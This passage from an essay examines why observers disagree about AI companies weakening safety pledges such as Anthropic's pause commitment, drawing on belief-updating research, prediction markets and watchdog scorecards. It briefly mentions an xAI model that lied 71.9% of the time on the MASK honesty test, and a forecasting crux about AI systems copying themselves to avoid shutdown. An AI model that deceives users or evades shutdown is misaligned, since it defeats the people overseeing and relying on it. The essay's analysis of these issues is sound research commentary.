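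These studies do not fully rule out Kahan's explanation. Tappin and colleagues chose statements with a partisan flavour but avoided the most entrenched disputes, such as gun control, where group loyalty should matter most. A clever person also has little to argue with in a bare TRUE or FALSE, unlike in a policy document or a table of statistics. And the second study takes each person's estimate of the signals' accuracy as given, so its calculation would treat an estimate distorted by wishful thinking as correct.

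The dispute remains open. Hutmacher and colleagues cite some studies in which people with better scientific reasoning or more open-minded habits of thought were less biased, and others in which able people used their reasoning skills to rationalize what they already believed. Further studies found no consistent link between bias and individual traits, including how much people enjoy thinking. Thaler's data give Kahan little support, since more educated participants were not noticeably more or less biased, although education is a rough measure of reasoning ability.

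Kahan's argument may also apply differently to specialists, because it starts from the fact that an ordinary person's mistaken belief has no practical consequences for her. A researcher who decides whether a model is safe to release can do harm by being wrong, so she has a stronger reason to be accurate. But she also works with people who know her opinions, and she could lose more than an ordinary voter by disagreeing with them.

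### Expecting opponents to come round

People who accuse others of bias usually have some idea of how an unbiased person would have reacted. Agranov and Detkova (2025) studied this expectation in *How We Think Others Update Beliefs*, asking some of their 603 American participants to predict how another participant's belief would change after a signal of known accuracy.

According to the theory they tested, each person should expect evidence to bring an opponent closer to her own view. Suppose Anne thinks there is an 80% chance that a statement is true and Bob thinks there is a 20% chance. Bob will see a signal that is right 90% of the time. If it says the statement is true, he will rise to 69%, and if it says the statement is false, he will fall to 3%. Anne thinks the statement is probably true, so she expects the first signal with a probability of 74%. Her forecast of his average belief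 is

(0.74 × 0.69) + (0.26 × 0.03) = 52%

By the same reasoning, Bob expects the signal to bring Anne down from 80% to 48%. Both reason correctly, though they can't both be right about which signal will appear. If the signal were right only 65% of the time, Anne should expect Bob to reach just 24%.

Participants expected opponents to move towards them but paid too little attention to the quality of the evidence. When two people's opinions were more than 40 percentage points apart, the average gap was 68 points, and participants expected it to shrink to 34 points after the more accurate signal and 42 after the less accurate one. For smaller disagreements, and for the two politically charged statements, the signal's accuracy made no clear difference to their forecasts. When two people already agreed, participants expected the evidence to move the other person little or not at all on average,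 as the martingale property requires.

Participants predicted other people's reactions quite well overall. They made their largest mistakes when the two people held extreme and opposite opinions, overestimating how far the other person would move towards them. Disputes over AI safety often involve such opinions. A critic who expected Anthropic's withdrawal of its pause commitment to win over the company's admirers may have expected too much. If so, their failure to move is weaker evidence of bias than she thinks. Anne and Bob also agree about how accurate the signal is, whereas observers who disagree about what a withdrawn pledge means have even less reason to expect each other to change their minds.

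The experiment also gives some reason not to take claims of certainty literally. Participants said a statement was certainly true or certainly false in 22% of cases, on average. Under Bayes' rule, no evidence can change the mind of someone who is fully certain, but when a signal contradicted these participants, their median confidence fell from 100% to 80%. Participants also gave new evidence less weight on political statements in general than on neutral ones, which could reflect either motivated reasoning or distrust.

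### How large and how general the bias is

Researchers have reported motivated reasoning on subjects from capital punishment to veganism and video games. Hutmacher and colleagues' review covers many of these studies but gives no single estimate of the effect's size. The evidence differs by stage of thinking. People remember information that fits their views slightly better than information that doesn't, though results vary widely between studies. They generally prefer to read things that agree with them, but some read the other side to learn what opponents think or to prepare a reply. The evidence is clearest for how people evaluate what they have read.

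Motive is only part of the explanation for biased judgements of evidence. In a 2024 experiment by Celniker and Ditto, participants said separately whether they thought a policy worked and whether they supported it. They then judged the methods of an invented study of the policy, and only some of them knew its results. Both their beliefs and their preferences biased their judgements. This is probably the most direct evidence that differing assumptions and motives operate together, although a person may believe that a policy works partly because she supports it.

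Researchers disagree more about the next step, when a person revises her belief. Thaler lists three earlier studies in which people learned more from good news than from bad, and five that found no such difference. He suspects that participants' general tendency to update too little hid the effect of motive, so he used messages that called for no updating. Some critics think that the asymmetry, where it appears, is a statistical artefact of the experiments' design.

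Hutmacher and colleagues also describe limits on the bias. People want to feel objective, so they need at least a plausible argument for the conclusion they prefer, and enough contrary evidence may eventually force them to give it up. They can't ignore reality where it affects them directly. For example, a runner gains nothing by believing she is exceptionally fast if her next race will show otherwise. Bias is greatest when information is ambiguous, as it is in vaguely worded safety frameworks.

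Expertise does not seem to fully protect people from bias. Hutmacher and colleagues cite research in which clinical psychologists preferred information that supported their existing diagnosis. That doesn't show whether experts are more or less biased than other people, and the psychologists may have preferred supporting information without wanting the diagnosis to be true. None of the experiments by Thaler, Tappin and colleagues, or Bolte and Fan tested specialists on evidence from their own field.

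The effect of money on reasoning depends on what it rewards. Paying people for accuracy can reduce motivated reasoning, according to Hutmacher and colleagues, but Thaler, like Bolte and Fan, found some bias among people paid to be accurate. A financial interest in one particular conclusion could instead bias reasoning, since Kunda listed material gain among the desires that could do so. Other psychologists think such desires bias reasoning only when they affect a person's sense of who she is, and the studies Thaler lists as finding no asymmetry include two about financial information.

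These results can't show how much owning shares in an AI company distorts its employees' judgement. An employee can feel better about her work if she believes that her company is careful, whether or not it is. But if she must decide when to sell her shares, a false belief about the company could cost her money. Owning shares may therefore give her a reason to deceive herself about the company's ethics and a reason to be realistic about its prospects.

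## Forecasts, compliance records and expert scorecards

Comparing the predictions of Anthropic's critics and defenders with what happened would test which side understood the company better, whatever their motives. But few observers wrote down predictions precise enough to check, and the organizations that monitor companies' promises tend to pay more attention to broken promises than to kept ones.

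### A bet on whether Anthropic would pause

In October 2023, about a month after Anthropic published its policy, a critic complained on LessWrong that the document was unclear about when the company would pause. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic replied that the conditions were "very clear" and that the critic evidently hadn't read it. He quoted the pause commitment and added that the security requirements "could trigger a pause all on their own". Mowshowitz quoted these remarks in 2026 as evidence of what Anthropic's staff had led people to expect.

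Oliver Habryka answered Hubinger at the time that the security requirements were a checklist Anthropic could complete whenever it liked. The work would cost money, but he couldn't imagine Anthropic wanting to continue scaling and being unable to. Hubinger said the order of events mattered, because Anthropic had promised to have the security in place before it had an ASL-3 model. If the model was ready first, the company would have to stop. He conceded that this was a fairly weak commitment to pause and that much depended on how Anthropic would define the next level, ASL-4.

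Neither man persuaded the other, but they turned part of the argument into a forecast. Hubinger thought the existing security commitments had a reasonable chance of leading to a pause, and Habryka opened a market on Manifold, a site where people bet play money on future events. In *Will Anthropic's RSP security commitments cause them to pause scaling*, traders bet on whether the commitments in force on 28 October 2023 would make Anthropic delay more powerful systems for at least a month. Habryka and Hubinger would decide the answer together once Anthropic reached ASL-4, or earlier if both thought it was unlikely to change. If they disagreed, Habryka would turn to a list of five arbiters. The third was Holden Karnofsky, who later led the rewrite of the policy.

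Soon after the market opened, a participant in the discussion reported a price of 35% and said it had made the commitment seem somewhat more concrete. Traders put the chance at 21% in February 2025, according to the market's page, at 11% that October, and at about zero by 1 April 2026.

Habryka's forecast has so far proved better than Hubinger's, but traders' questions showed early on that the result might reveal little. One trader expected any pause to be short and bring only token improvements, and gave a 5% chance of a pause long enough to solve the safety problems. Another asked what would happen if Anthropic replaced the commitments. Habryka seems to have meant that a pause under clearly stricter commitments would still count. If the new commitments were merely different, he would resolve the question as "No", because the old ones would not really have mattered.

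A "No" can therefore mean either that Anthropic met its security standard in time and never needed to pause, as the policy's designers wanted, or that it dropped the promise when keeping it became burdensome. Both partly happened. Anthropic activated its ASL-3 protections in May 2025, apparently without pausing, and withdrew the general commitment nine months later, before it had to meet the stricter requirements of the next level. Habryka argued in 2023 that Anthropic would simply complete the checklist, and the events of 2025 support him. The market provides much less evidence about the more serious charge that Anthropic would abandon a promise that really constrained it.

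The market may also be hard to resolve. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) keeps the safety levels only in an appendix of notes, so the company may never declare that it has reached ASL-4. An unannounced pause would also be hard to detect. Hubinger said in 2023 that he didn't know whether Anthropic would tell the public if it paused internally.

After Anthropic withdrew the commitment, Hubinger said he had only been answering a critic's claim that the policy did not specify where the lines were. It did specify them, he said, but he had not claimed that Anthropic would never move them. He also said people should now put less faith in such policies, because the plan had been for governments to turn them into regulation, which had become extremely unlikely. Habryka replied that the policy had never mentioned the most important condition, which was whether Anthropic's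 leaders still thought pausing was a good idea.

Hubinger's account fits his first reply in 2023 well, but it is harder to reconcile with his later insistence, in the same discussion, that Anthropic had already committed to pausing in some circumstances. It was natural to read this as meaning that the company would pause, not that it would pause unless it changed the policy.

### How little one question can settle

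Neither Hubinger nor Habryka gave a probability in the exchange, so the following numbers are only illustrative. Suppose a trusting observer gave a pause a 35% chance, the market's early price, and a doubtful observer gave it 5%. The trusting observer then gave the actual outcome 65% and the doubtful one gave it 95%. The likelihood ratio is

0.95 / 0.65 = 1.46

so someone who had been undecided about which of them understood Anthropic better should now favour the doubter with 59% confidence. A pause would have been far more informative. It was seven times as probable on the trusting view, and would have moved the same person to 88% confidence in the trusting observer.

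If six questions like this one all resolved as the doubter expected, the odds would reach nearly 10 to 1. But the questions would have to be independent, and six questions about Anthropic's policy would not be, since a single rewrite of the policy could decide them all. The falling price also doesn't show that the early traders were foolish, because events with a 35% chance fail to happen about two times in three.

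Small differences in wording can also change who looks right. Manifold's question *Will OpenAI, DeepMind, or Anthropic announce a pause on large training runs* covered a pause of any length before 2026, provided the company announced it and cited safety. It would have counted a one-day halt announced in a press release, which Habryka's market would not, and excluded a secret three-month halt, which Habryka's market could have counted. OpenAI's two-week halt to reinforcement learning in August 2026 came too late for the Manifold question. If the deadline had been a year later, traders would probably have argued about whether the halt paused "all training runs above a certain size", as the question required.

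### Predictions without dates

Mowshowitz went further than most commentators in saying what would prove him wrong. He expects that if stopping would require a large sacrifice, Anthropic will use its competitors as an excuse to go ahead, almost regardless of the risk. He promised to admit his mistake if the company instead makes that sacrifice and pauses for a long time, and he asked readers to remind him of the promise.

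He gave no probability and no minimum length for a pause, and without a deadline his prediction can never be confirmed. If Anthropic never builds a model that it considers too dangerous to continue with, the absence of a pause will also reveal little about how it uses its rivals as an excuse.

Eliezer Yudkowsky's claim that he called the policy empty from the start is harder to check. A reader of Mowshowitz's article on LessWrong wanted to give Yudkowsky credit, but first asked for a link to where he had said so in advance. Without the original statement, nobody can tell how confident he was or what he thought would happen.

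Some critics did leave a dated record of their predictions. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Gallagher cites Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht, who wrote in July 2024 that companies "can and will easily" discard such policies once they become inconvenient. They argued that investors and suppliers of computing power would not tolerate commitments that reduced returns. Anthropic dropped its pledge 19 months later and blamed competition, which is close to the reason they had given. They too gave no probability, but a dated prediction is better evidence of foresight than a recollection.

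Yudkowsky has also made a broader claim that others can test. As far as he could recall, AI companies that promised to do something safe and expensive later had always backed out when the time came. He allowed one exception, DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis, who accepted a lower offer for his company in return for an ethics board. OpenAI's halt in August looks like another exception, though OpenAI gave up little, since it reported halting for only two weeks.

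### What the watchdogs count

Gallagher was writing for the Midas Project, a nonprofit that uses a dashboard called Watchtower to record changes to companies' safety policies and what it considers violations of them. She sorts recent cases by whether the company evaded the rules, ignored them or changed them.

The clearest breach is xAI's. In August 2025 the company said it would not deploy a model that lied more than 50% of the time on a test called MASK. A week later it released a coding model that lied 71.9% of the time on that test. xAI replied that the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding.

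The OpenAI and Google cases involve more interpretation. OpenAI classed GPT-5.3-Codex as highly capable in cybersecurity, which Gallagher thinks should have triggered safeguards against misaligned behaviour. OpenAI called its own wording ambiguous and said it had meant those safeguards only for models that could also act independently for long periods, an ability it had no robust way to measure. Google released an improved version of its "Deep Think" mode in February 2026. It told the Midas Project that its evaluations of the older Gemini 3 Pro still applied and that further tests had shown the model was safe to launch. A week later it released Gemini 3.1 Pro, and Gallagher infers that Deep Think users had already been running the new model.

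Her list includes Anthropic for changing its rules, which is not a breach. She objects to version 3.0 of its scaling policy and to a separate, thinner document that Anthropic published to comply with California's law. She argues that the detailed promises in the scaling policy remain voluntary because the legal duty applies to the thinner document.

These are reasonable things for a watchdog to record, but they don't show how often companies break their promises. Gallagher concludes that commitments seem to give way when they conflict with releasing a model. To test this, she would also need cases where a company delayed or changed a release to honour its framework, and she lists none. She also includes a later xAI model under "ignoring the rules". Its score of 49% may well deserve suspicion for being so close to the limit, but it was within the limit xAI had set.

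An earlier Midas project did start from a complete list. The Midas Project (2025) checked whether the sixteen companies that made promises at the Seoul summit had kept them, and reported that most had missed at least one component. That count groups a company that missed one component with a company that did nothing, but the project also rated each company separately and found strengths in some policies.

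The project advocates having independent bodies under government oversight write safety standards, much as an independent board writes American accounting rules, so evidence that self-regulation fails helps its case. But Gallagher prints the companies' replies and acknowledges policy writer Dean Ball's argument that AI is changing too fast for legislators to set the best standards now.

Stelling and colleagues at the nonprofit SaferAI scored the text of twelve companies' frameworks, without counting breaches. Anthropic came first with 34% and Cohere last with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that copied the best practice of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54%. Because the scores ignore conduct, a company that broke its detailed promises could outrank one that made few promises and kept them all.

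The study is unusually easy to check because the researchers published a score, quotations from the framework and their reasons for each of 780 combinations of company and criterion. But their standard comes from a proposal that SaferAI researchers helped write, and it includes a commitment to pause if a company can't put adequate safeguards in place. An observer who thinks it's useless for one company to pause alone would see no reason to mark a company down for omitting that commitment. The researchers also found that some commitments had weakened between versions, and noted that outsiders can't easily tell a sensible adjustment from a retreat without a changelog and reasons for the changes.

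### Seven reviewers and one average

The most prominent scorecard is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). For the summer edition, the institute's staff gathered evidence on nine companies up to 3 June and arranged it under 37 indicators in six domains, from risk assessment to whistleblowing. Seven outside experts then graded the companies. Anthropic received the highest overall score, 2.66 (C+) on a scale where an A is worth 4. OpenAI scored 2.28, Google DeepMind 2.01 and Meta 1.32. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. OpenAI's letter grade is a C in the main table and a C+ in the text, so readers can conclude either that its grade fell from the previous winter's C+ or that it did not change.

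The institute said that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all "weakened or voided" pledges to pause unilaterally. It recommended that Anthropic reverse the change in version 3.0. But the reviewers gave Anthropic's safety framework a B−, the best mark in that domain. A person could cite the same index to argue either that Anthropic had betrayed its principles or that it still had the best policy in the industry.

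The institute lists each leading company's progress beside its recommendations, so it gives more space to good conduct than the Midas Project does. The institute does not define a breach or calculate how often companies keep their promises. It relies mainly on public information and has to assume that official reports are truthful.

The institute campaigns for strong action against catastrophic risks from AI, and says it publishes the index partly to put reputational pressure on companies. One indicator records whether a company has endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence until there is scientific consensus that it would be safe, so the grades partly reflect agreement with a political position. The Axios article *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* noted that several of the reviewers share the institute's concerns. Mistral complained to Axios that the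 approach penalizes companies that let customers download models and add their own safeguards.

The seven reviewers had the same evidence, so their individual grades would help show how informed people disagree, but the institute keeps those grades confidential and publishes averages. An average of 2.0 could come from seven Cs or from three As, one C and three Fs. Even the individual grades would not fully show whether two reviewers had interpreted the same fact differently, because reviewers chose their own weights for the indicators and not all of them graded every domain.

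In the written comments, some reviewers found little to evaluate in the whistleblowing records of DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, while others pointed out that nobody had reported any retaliation there. Elsewhere, the averages may have hidden disagreement. In the detailed findings, one reviewer judged that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". The institute's summary attributed this view to "reviewers", and Axios's article attributed it to the panel. The other six reviewers may have agreed, but the published material doesn't show that they did.

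The scorecards also aren't fully independent. The institute took its indicators for safety frameworks from SaferAI and used SaferAI's evidence, though its own panel did the grading. Treating the two sets of low marks as separate confirmations counts part of the evidence twice.

### Forecasters who worked with their opponents

The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs large prediction studies, measured disagreement more directly. In April and May 2023 it brought together 22 people with opposed views on whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, March 2024) reports the results.

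The eleven sceptics included nine "superforecasters", people with excellent records of predicting world events. The eleven concerned participants were specialists, whom the researchers found through the effective altruism movement and staff at Open Philanthropy, the project's funder. Over eight weeks, participants read background material, made forecasts and argued online and in video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this and the median concerned participant 31.

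The two groups barely converged, with the sceptics' median estimate rising from 0.10% to 0.12% and the concerned group's falling from 25% to 20%. Some of that fall had little to do with the sceptics' arguments, since three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates cited the greater attention that policymakers and the public had paid to AI risk since the release of GPT-4. Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the remaining gap, because each group could summarize the other's case well.

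Participants also looked for "cruxes", questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would change their estimates. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that an AI system could copy itself and avoid being shut down. The sceptics would worry more if evaluators found this, and the concerned group would worry less if years passed without such a finding. Either result should narrow the gap, but on average the gap for a typical pair would shrink only from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5, or by roughly 5%. Some other questions would be expected to widen it.

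The two groups generally found different questions informative, so evidence that changed one group's views would often not change the other's. The concerned participants would learn most from progress in alignment research, and the sceptics from new lethal technologies or from AI systems that harmfully sought power. Much of the rest of the disagreement concerned timing and general outlook. The median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, and the median sceptic in 2450. But the groups gave fairly similar estimates of the chance that AI would cause extinction or other severe harm within the next thousand years, at 40% for the concerned participants and 30% for the sceptics.

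Another informative question for each group was whether its own peers would change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is mainly because a trusted colleague's change of mind would suggest that important new information had appeared. Simply deferring to colleagues would produce the same answer, and the researchers left open how much motives contributed to the overall disagreement.

The sample was small, and the researchers chose participants for their strong disagreement. Still, they had far more time and encouragement to understand each other than people arguing about Anthropic online. The best near-term question they could find would close only a twentieth of the gap, so one dropped pledge is unlikely to bring together observers with similarly deep differences. Limited movement is also common when academic opponents collaborate. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from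 the adversaries*, about 34% of the scholars surveyed reported that beliefs had shifted, 24% reported no shift, and 41% said it was complicated.

By mid-2025, the Forecasting Research Institute could score 38 short-term questions from a larger tournament it had run in 2022 with 80 experts and 89 superforecasters. Its *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that the two groups were about equally accurate overall. But both underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters more than the experts, as the institute explained in *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. According to the reference site Longterm Wiki, the superforecasters had given an average chance of 9.7% to AI advances that then occurred, compared with 24.6% from the experts.

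This counts in favour of the people who expected fast progress, but it doesn't show that they were right about catastrophe. In the 2023 project, neither group had expected progress in most AI capabilities to change its estimate of the danger much, so by their own account the sceptics had little reason to raise theirs when benchmark scores were higher than they expected. In November 2025 the institute started a panel of 339 experts who make new forecasts about AI roughly every month, which gives researchers a record of their beliefs before and after each event.

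## Tests that could tell the explanations apart for AI companies

Explaining why observers disagree about a safety retreat doesn't settle which of them is right about the company. Evidence that one side is biased doesn't vindicate the other, because a spiteful critic may still be correct about the company's leaders. A defender who reasons perfectly from a false assumption can still be wrong.

No published study appears to have measured either thing for AI companies, though a few come close. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* summarizes the institute's 2023 project, in which sceptics and concerned specialists forecast what would change their minds about the danger from AI, not about any company's motives. *Why They Disagree* breaks arguments about AI risk on Lex Fridman's podcast into definitional, factual, causal and moral premises.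 In *Transparency and Public Communication Foster Trust in AI Companies*, Prissé, Mussagulova and Ho used short descriptions of companies to find which traits make the public trust them. To explain polarization, researchers would have to compare how people with opposed views react to the same decision. They could adapt four existing methods.

### Fixing the assumption about lone pauses

In the invented example of the dropped pledge, observers A and B disagreed because A doubted that a lone pause would reduce risk and B believed it would. To remove that difference, a researcher could ask people who follow AI companies how confident they are that a particular company puts safety first, then describe a scenario in which it drops a pause commitment. Half of them, chosen at random, would read that the company's leaders knew a lone pause would lead rivals to slow down too. The others would read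 that the leaders knew rivals would overtake the company. Everyone would then state their confidence again.

Using the probabilities they agree on, A and B both calculate a likelihood ratio of 0.1 / 0.5 = 0.2 if a lone pause helps and 0.8 / 0.5 = 1.6 if it does not.

| Confidence that the company puts safety first | Before | After, if a lone pause helps | After, if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|
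| Observer A | 70% | 32% | 79% |
| Observer B | 40% | 12% | 52% |

If differing assumptions explain the polarization, both observers will lower their estimates in one scenario and raise them in the other. If wishes explain it, admirers will resist lowering theirs and critics will resist raising theirs, and some may still move the wrong way. The researcher would need to compare likelihood ratios rather than percentage-point changes, because the same evidence lowers A's estimate by 38 points and B's by 28. She would also have to specify how often an ordinary profit-seeking company drops such a pledge, since observers who agree about lone pauses can still diverge if they disagree about that rate.

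Participants may not fully accept what the scenario tells them. Osherson, a psychologist at Princeton, reports three experiments in which supposing that something was true affected people's judgements less than learning that it was true. Participants may also replace the fixed assumption with a new one. Papakonstantinou, Leong and Lagnado (2024), in *Humans generate auxiliary hypotheses to resolve conflicts in observational data*, studied how people use new assumptions to avoid changing their beliefs. A defender who reads that a lone pause would have worked might decide that the company had secret information about a reckless rival. The researcher could ask for reasons and rule out that possibility in a second scenario. A participant who needs a new assumption each time is probably protecting a conclusion, though a single new assumption is only weak evidence of this.

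Even if everyone's reactions changed as the table predicts, the experiment would show that the assumption determines the reaction, but not why people held the assumption.

### Changing the company's name

A researcher could also show participants the same policy change and vary only the company's name. If participants judged the change more leniently when it was attributed to a company they liked, they might be biased, but they might also be taking the companies' records into account.

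Those records differ. Zhu found that Anthropic had published a full marked-up comparison for every revision of its policy from version 2.2 onward, while xAI had published no account of any of its four revisions. Where companies described their changes without a full comparison, they left out 30% of material changes and mentioned another third only vaguely. They were also less likely to clearly identify changes that weakened their policies than changes that strengthened them. Readers therefore have good reason to trust the phrase "minor clarifications" more from some companies than from others.

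One solution is to ask a question whose answer doesn't depend on the company's record, such as whether the new sentence requires less than the old one. Another is to vary whether participants learn the company's name before or after they read the text. Little and Nunnari (2025), in *Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?*, rely on the fact that a Bayesian reaches the same final belief whatever order the information comes in. The name may legitimately matter a great deal, but it should matter equally in either order. If it matters more when it comes first, it has probably influenced how people read the text.

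Little and Nunnari ran two experiments on American ballot propositions. In the first, endorsements from a participant's own party had more than twice as much influence on voting intentions as a reason in favour of the proposition, but showing the endorsements first did not increase their influence. In the second, participants had to argue for or against a proposition. Among those who learned their side only after reading the information, participants who had to argue for the proposition were about 7% more likely to say they would vote for it than those who had to argue against it. The difference was nearly 12% among those who knew their side from the start.

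These results suggest that a test of AI observers should include people who have to argue a side. Some participants would only evaluate the policy change, while others would be assigned to write a post attacking or defending the company. Some of the writers would learn their side before reading the text, and the rest afterward. Little and Nunnari speculate that politicians and activists may be more prone to motivated reasoning than ordinary voters because they spend so much time arguing. The same may be true of people who argue about AI companies for a living.

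Order can also matter for innocent reasons. Little and Nunnari cite an old experiment in which people remembered vague sentences better if they knew beforehand that the topic was doing laundry. Readers may likewise follow a vague safety policy more easily if they already know whose it is. Specialists may also recognize a real revision, whichever company the researcher attributes it to.

### Recording reactions in advance

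Before a company next revises its policy, a researcher could ask observers how confident they are that it puts safety first and how likely they think it is to keep a particular commitment. The researcher would also ask how confident they would be if the company kept the commitment and if it dropped it, then ask for their confidence again after the decision. A, for example, should predict a small rise in confidence if the company drops its pledge and a somewhat larger fall if it keeps the pledge. If A reasons consistently, the actual change should be close to the prediction. A motivated observer's confidence would change as much as she predicted after welcome news but less than she predicted after unwelcome news.

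Lilley and Wheaton (2024), in *Are Preconceptions Postconceptions?*, did something similar with 2,000 Americans and nine issues. For each issue, they told some participants a fact, such as how many recent years were among the hottest on record. They asked others what they would think if the same figure were true, and a control group gave their opinions without seeing it. Those asked to suppose the figure was true predicted clearly different opinions from the control group's. But those who learned that it was true held much the same opinions as the control group, and this failure to change was greatest when the fact was unwelcome.

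Even people with no stake in the evidence reason differently about it when it is hypothetical than when it is real. Aina, Amelio and Brütt (2024), in *Contingent Belief Updating*, had participants guess which of two bags a coloured ball came from. Those who considered one hypothetical draw made errors more than 50% larger than those who had seen the ball, and they tended to react too little. This can't explain Lilley and Wheaton's result, because people who react too little to hypothetical evidence should change more than they predicted once the evidence is real. A better objection is that some of Lilley and Wheaton's participants may have exaggerated how much they would change, without resisting the fact itself, because people like to appear open-minded, as Lilley and Wheaton suspected. Many of the opinions also concerned what governments should do, and Bayes' rule doesn't determine how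 far those should change.

In Aina and colleagues' experiment, considering both outcomes side by side removed the extra error only when the two possible signals were equally informative. When they weren't, participants tended to treat them as if they were. Keeping and dropping a pledge usually aren't equally informative. In the invented example, if a lone pause helps, dropping the pledge has a likelihood ratio of 0.2, while keeping it has a ratio of only 0.9 / 0.5 = 1.8. An observer who treated the two as equally informative might predict too large a rise in her trust if the company kept its pledge, and then look stubborn when her trust rose only slightly.

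Recording predictions could also reveal an error that comes from neither wishful thinking nor different assumptions. *Weighting Models* reports experiments in which participants most often put all their weight on whichever explanation best fitted the data, and frequently became more certain whatever the data showed. A would make this error by deciding that lone pauses are certainly useless if the company withdrew its pledge, and that they certainly help if it kept the pledge. A's confidence in the company would then rise from 70% to 79% after a withdrawal and to 81% after a kept pledge. Even B would trust the company more in both cases. Each explanation is reasonable by itself, but choosing between them after seeing the outcome breaks the martingale property.

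A real decision also comes with details that nobody predicted, and these can justify a different reaction. Researchers should therefore ask about several versions of the decision, such as openly withdrawing a pledge while adding new safeguards, or quietly deleting it. The most informative participants would be those who hope for one outcome but expect another, such as an employee who wants the company to keep its pledge but thinks it won't.

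### Using Thaler's design for company conduct

Thaler's experiment on trust in news could be adapted with little change. Participants would guess a figure about a company's conduct, such as the percentage of its policy changes that weakened a commitment. They would then read a message saying the true figure was higher or lower than their guess, and judge whether it came from a truthful source or a false one.

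In Thaler's model, a person's trust in the source after the message is

log-odds after = log-odds before + log(likelihood ratio) + φ × (appeal if the source is right − appeal if it is wrong)

where φ measures how easily wishes influence her. The message has a likelihood ratio of 1, and the logarithm of 1 is 0, so only a wish can change her trust. If differing assumptions fully explain the dispute, critics and defenders should trust "higher" and "lower" equally. If wishes contribute, critics should put more trust in messages that the company weakened more commitments than they had guessed, and defenders should put more trust in messages that it weakened fewer. Questions with no emotional appeal, such as the number of words in the policy, would show how people answer when they have nothing to protect.

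Such an experiment would not need many specialists. Thaler's gap of 9 percentage points had a standard error of 0.6, with about 900 people in the main analysis. If 90 people each answered as many questions, the standard error would be about 1.9 points, still small enough to detect a gap of that size.

Specialists' knowledge would be a bigger problem, because the calculation assumes that a participant's guess is never exactly right and so fails for someone who remembers the published figure. Researchers would need to use unpublished facts. They would also have to find out what each participant wants to believe, since a critic who dreads a catastrophe may hope that a company is careful. Even a clear result would show only that wishes affect how these people judge news about companies, not how much of their disagreement about a particular retreat comes from wishes.

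### Evidence about the company itself

None of these experiments would show whether a company that dropped a pledge puts safety first. Evidence on that question can bring observers closer together if they would interpret it the same way despite their different assumptions. Another lone pause by the company would be a poor test, because A and B would interpret it differently again.

A secret, expensive delay by a company with a clear lead would be more informative. Such a company can delay a model without letting a less careful competitor overtake it, so the usual argument against pausing alone mostly doesn't apply. If outsiders learn of the delay only later, the company can't have acted for publicity. An observer would still need to know that the model worked well enough to sell. Such evidence will be rare. The Forecasting Research Institute has suggested looking for "red and green flags",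 unlikely events that would greatly change one side's mind. A delay of this kind would be a green flag.

Internal documents could show why a company changed its policy when it did. Williams and Freund write that Anthropic's old policy would have required the company to make an "affirmative case" that it had reduced the risks to acceptable levels if a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher. Version 3.0 removed that threshold and kept only a higher one. The critics' interpretation would gain support if the documents showed that leaders decided to remove the threshold just after a model came close to it, and discussed mainly lost sales. The defenders' interpretation would gain support if the documents showed that leaders had rejected the threshold on technical grounds long before any model approached it. A model's test results alone would be less informative,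 because Karnofsky has said publicly that leaders thought they might reach the next major thresholds within two years.

Whether a company supports binding law is a test that avoids the dispute over pausing alone, since a law would restrain its rivals too. Williams and Freund argued in March 2026 that a company that blames competition for its retreat should, by its own reasoning, push for stronger regulation. They thought Anthropic was doing less than that reasoning called for, though they acknowledged the difficult political environment.

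The public is suspicious of such support. In Verasight's survey of 1,690 adults, *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026), 43% said that AI companies' proposals for regulating their own industry were designed mainly to benefit the companies, and 9% said mainly to protect the public. Suspicion is reasonable if a company proposes rules that it already meets and its competitors don't, but less so if it campaigns for a law that could stop its own next release. In the same survey, 80% favoured giving the federal government the power to block a risky system.

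Suppose a company that puts safety first has a 40% chance of campaigning for such a law, and one that doesn't has a 10% chance. The likelihood ratio is then 4. After the dropped pledge, A was 75% confident that the company puts safety first, and B was 18% confident. If the company campaigned for the law, A would rise to 92% and B to 48%. If it did not, the ratio would be 0.6 / 0.9, or about 0.67, and they would fall to 67% and 13%. Either way, both would move in the same direction but still disagree.

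Observers can also check whether a company carries out the measures it offered in place of its old promise, such as Anthropic's roadmap and regular Risk Reports. Publishing a report on time is easy, so the chance of it might be 90% for a company that puts safety first and 75% for one that does not. A punctual report then has a likelihood ratio of 1.2, which would raise A's estimate from 75% to 79% and B's from 18% to 21%. A missed report has a ratio of 0.1 / 0.25 = 0.4, which would lower A's estimate to 55% and B's to 8%. Under these assumptions, a missed report would be much more informative than a punctual one.

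The content of the reports matters more than their timing. Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact. The company has also promised to make a significant effort to match a competitor's more effective safeguards if it can do so at similar cost. That promise would be harder to meet only on paper, because outsiders could see when a rival introduced a better safeguard and how long Anthropic took to follow. Version 3.0 also provides for a yearly third-party review of whether the company has complied with its main procedural commitments. Publishing a critical review in full would be stronger evidence of good faith than publishing a favourable summary.

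### Checking one's own reaction

A reader can try two of these methods on herself before the next announcement. She starts by writing down how confident she is that the company puts safety first, how likely it is to keep a specific commitment, and how confident she would be after each outcome. Then she checks the arithmetic. Suppose she is 60% confident now and thinks there is a 70% chance that the company will keep the commitment. She expects to be 65% confident if it does and 30% if it doesn't. Her average is

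(0.7 × 65) + (0.3 × 30) = 54.5%

which is too low. If a broken commitment really would reduce her confidence to 30%, a kept one should raise it to about 73%. If she is unwilling to give the company that much credit, she should expect a smaller fall, raise her estimate of the chance that it will keep its word, or lower her present confidence.

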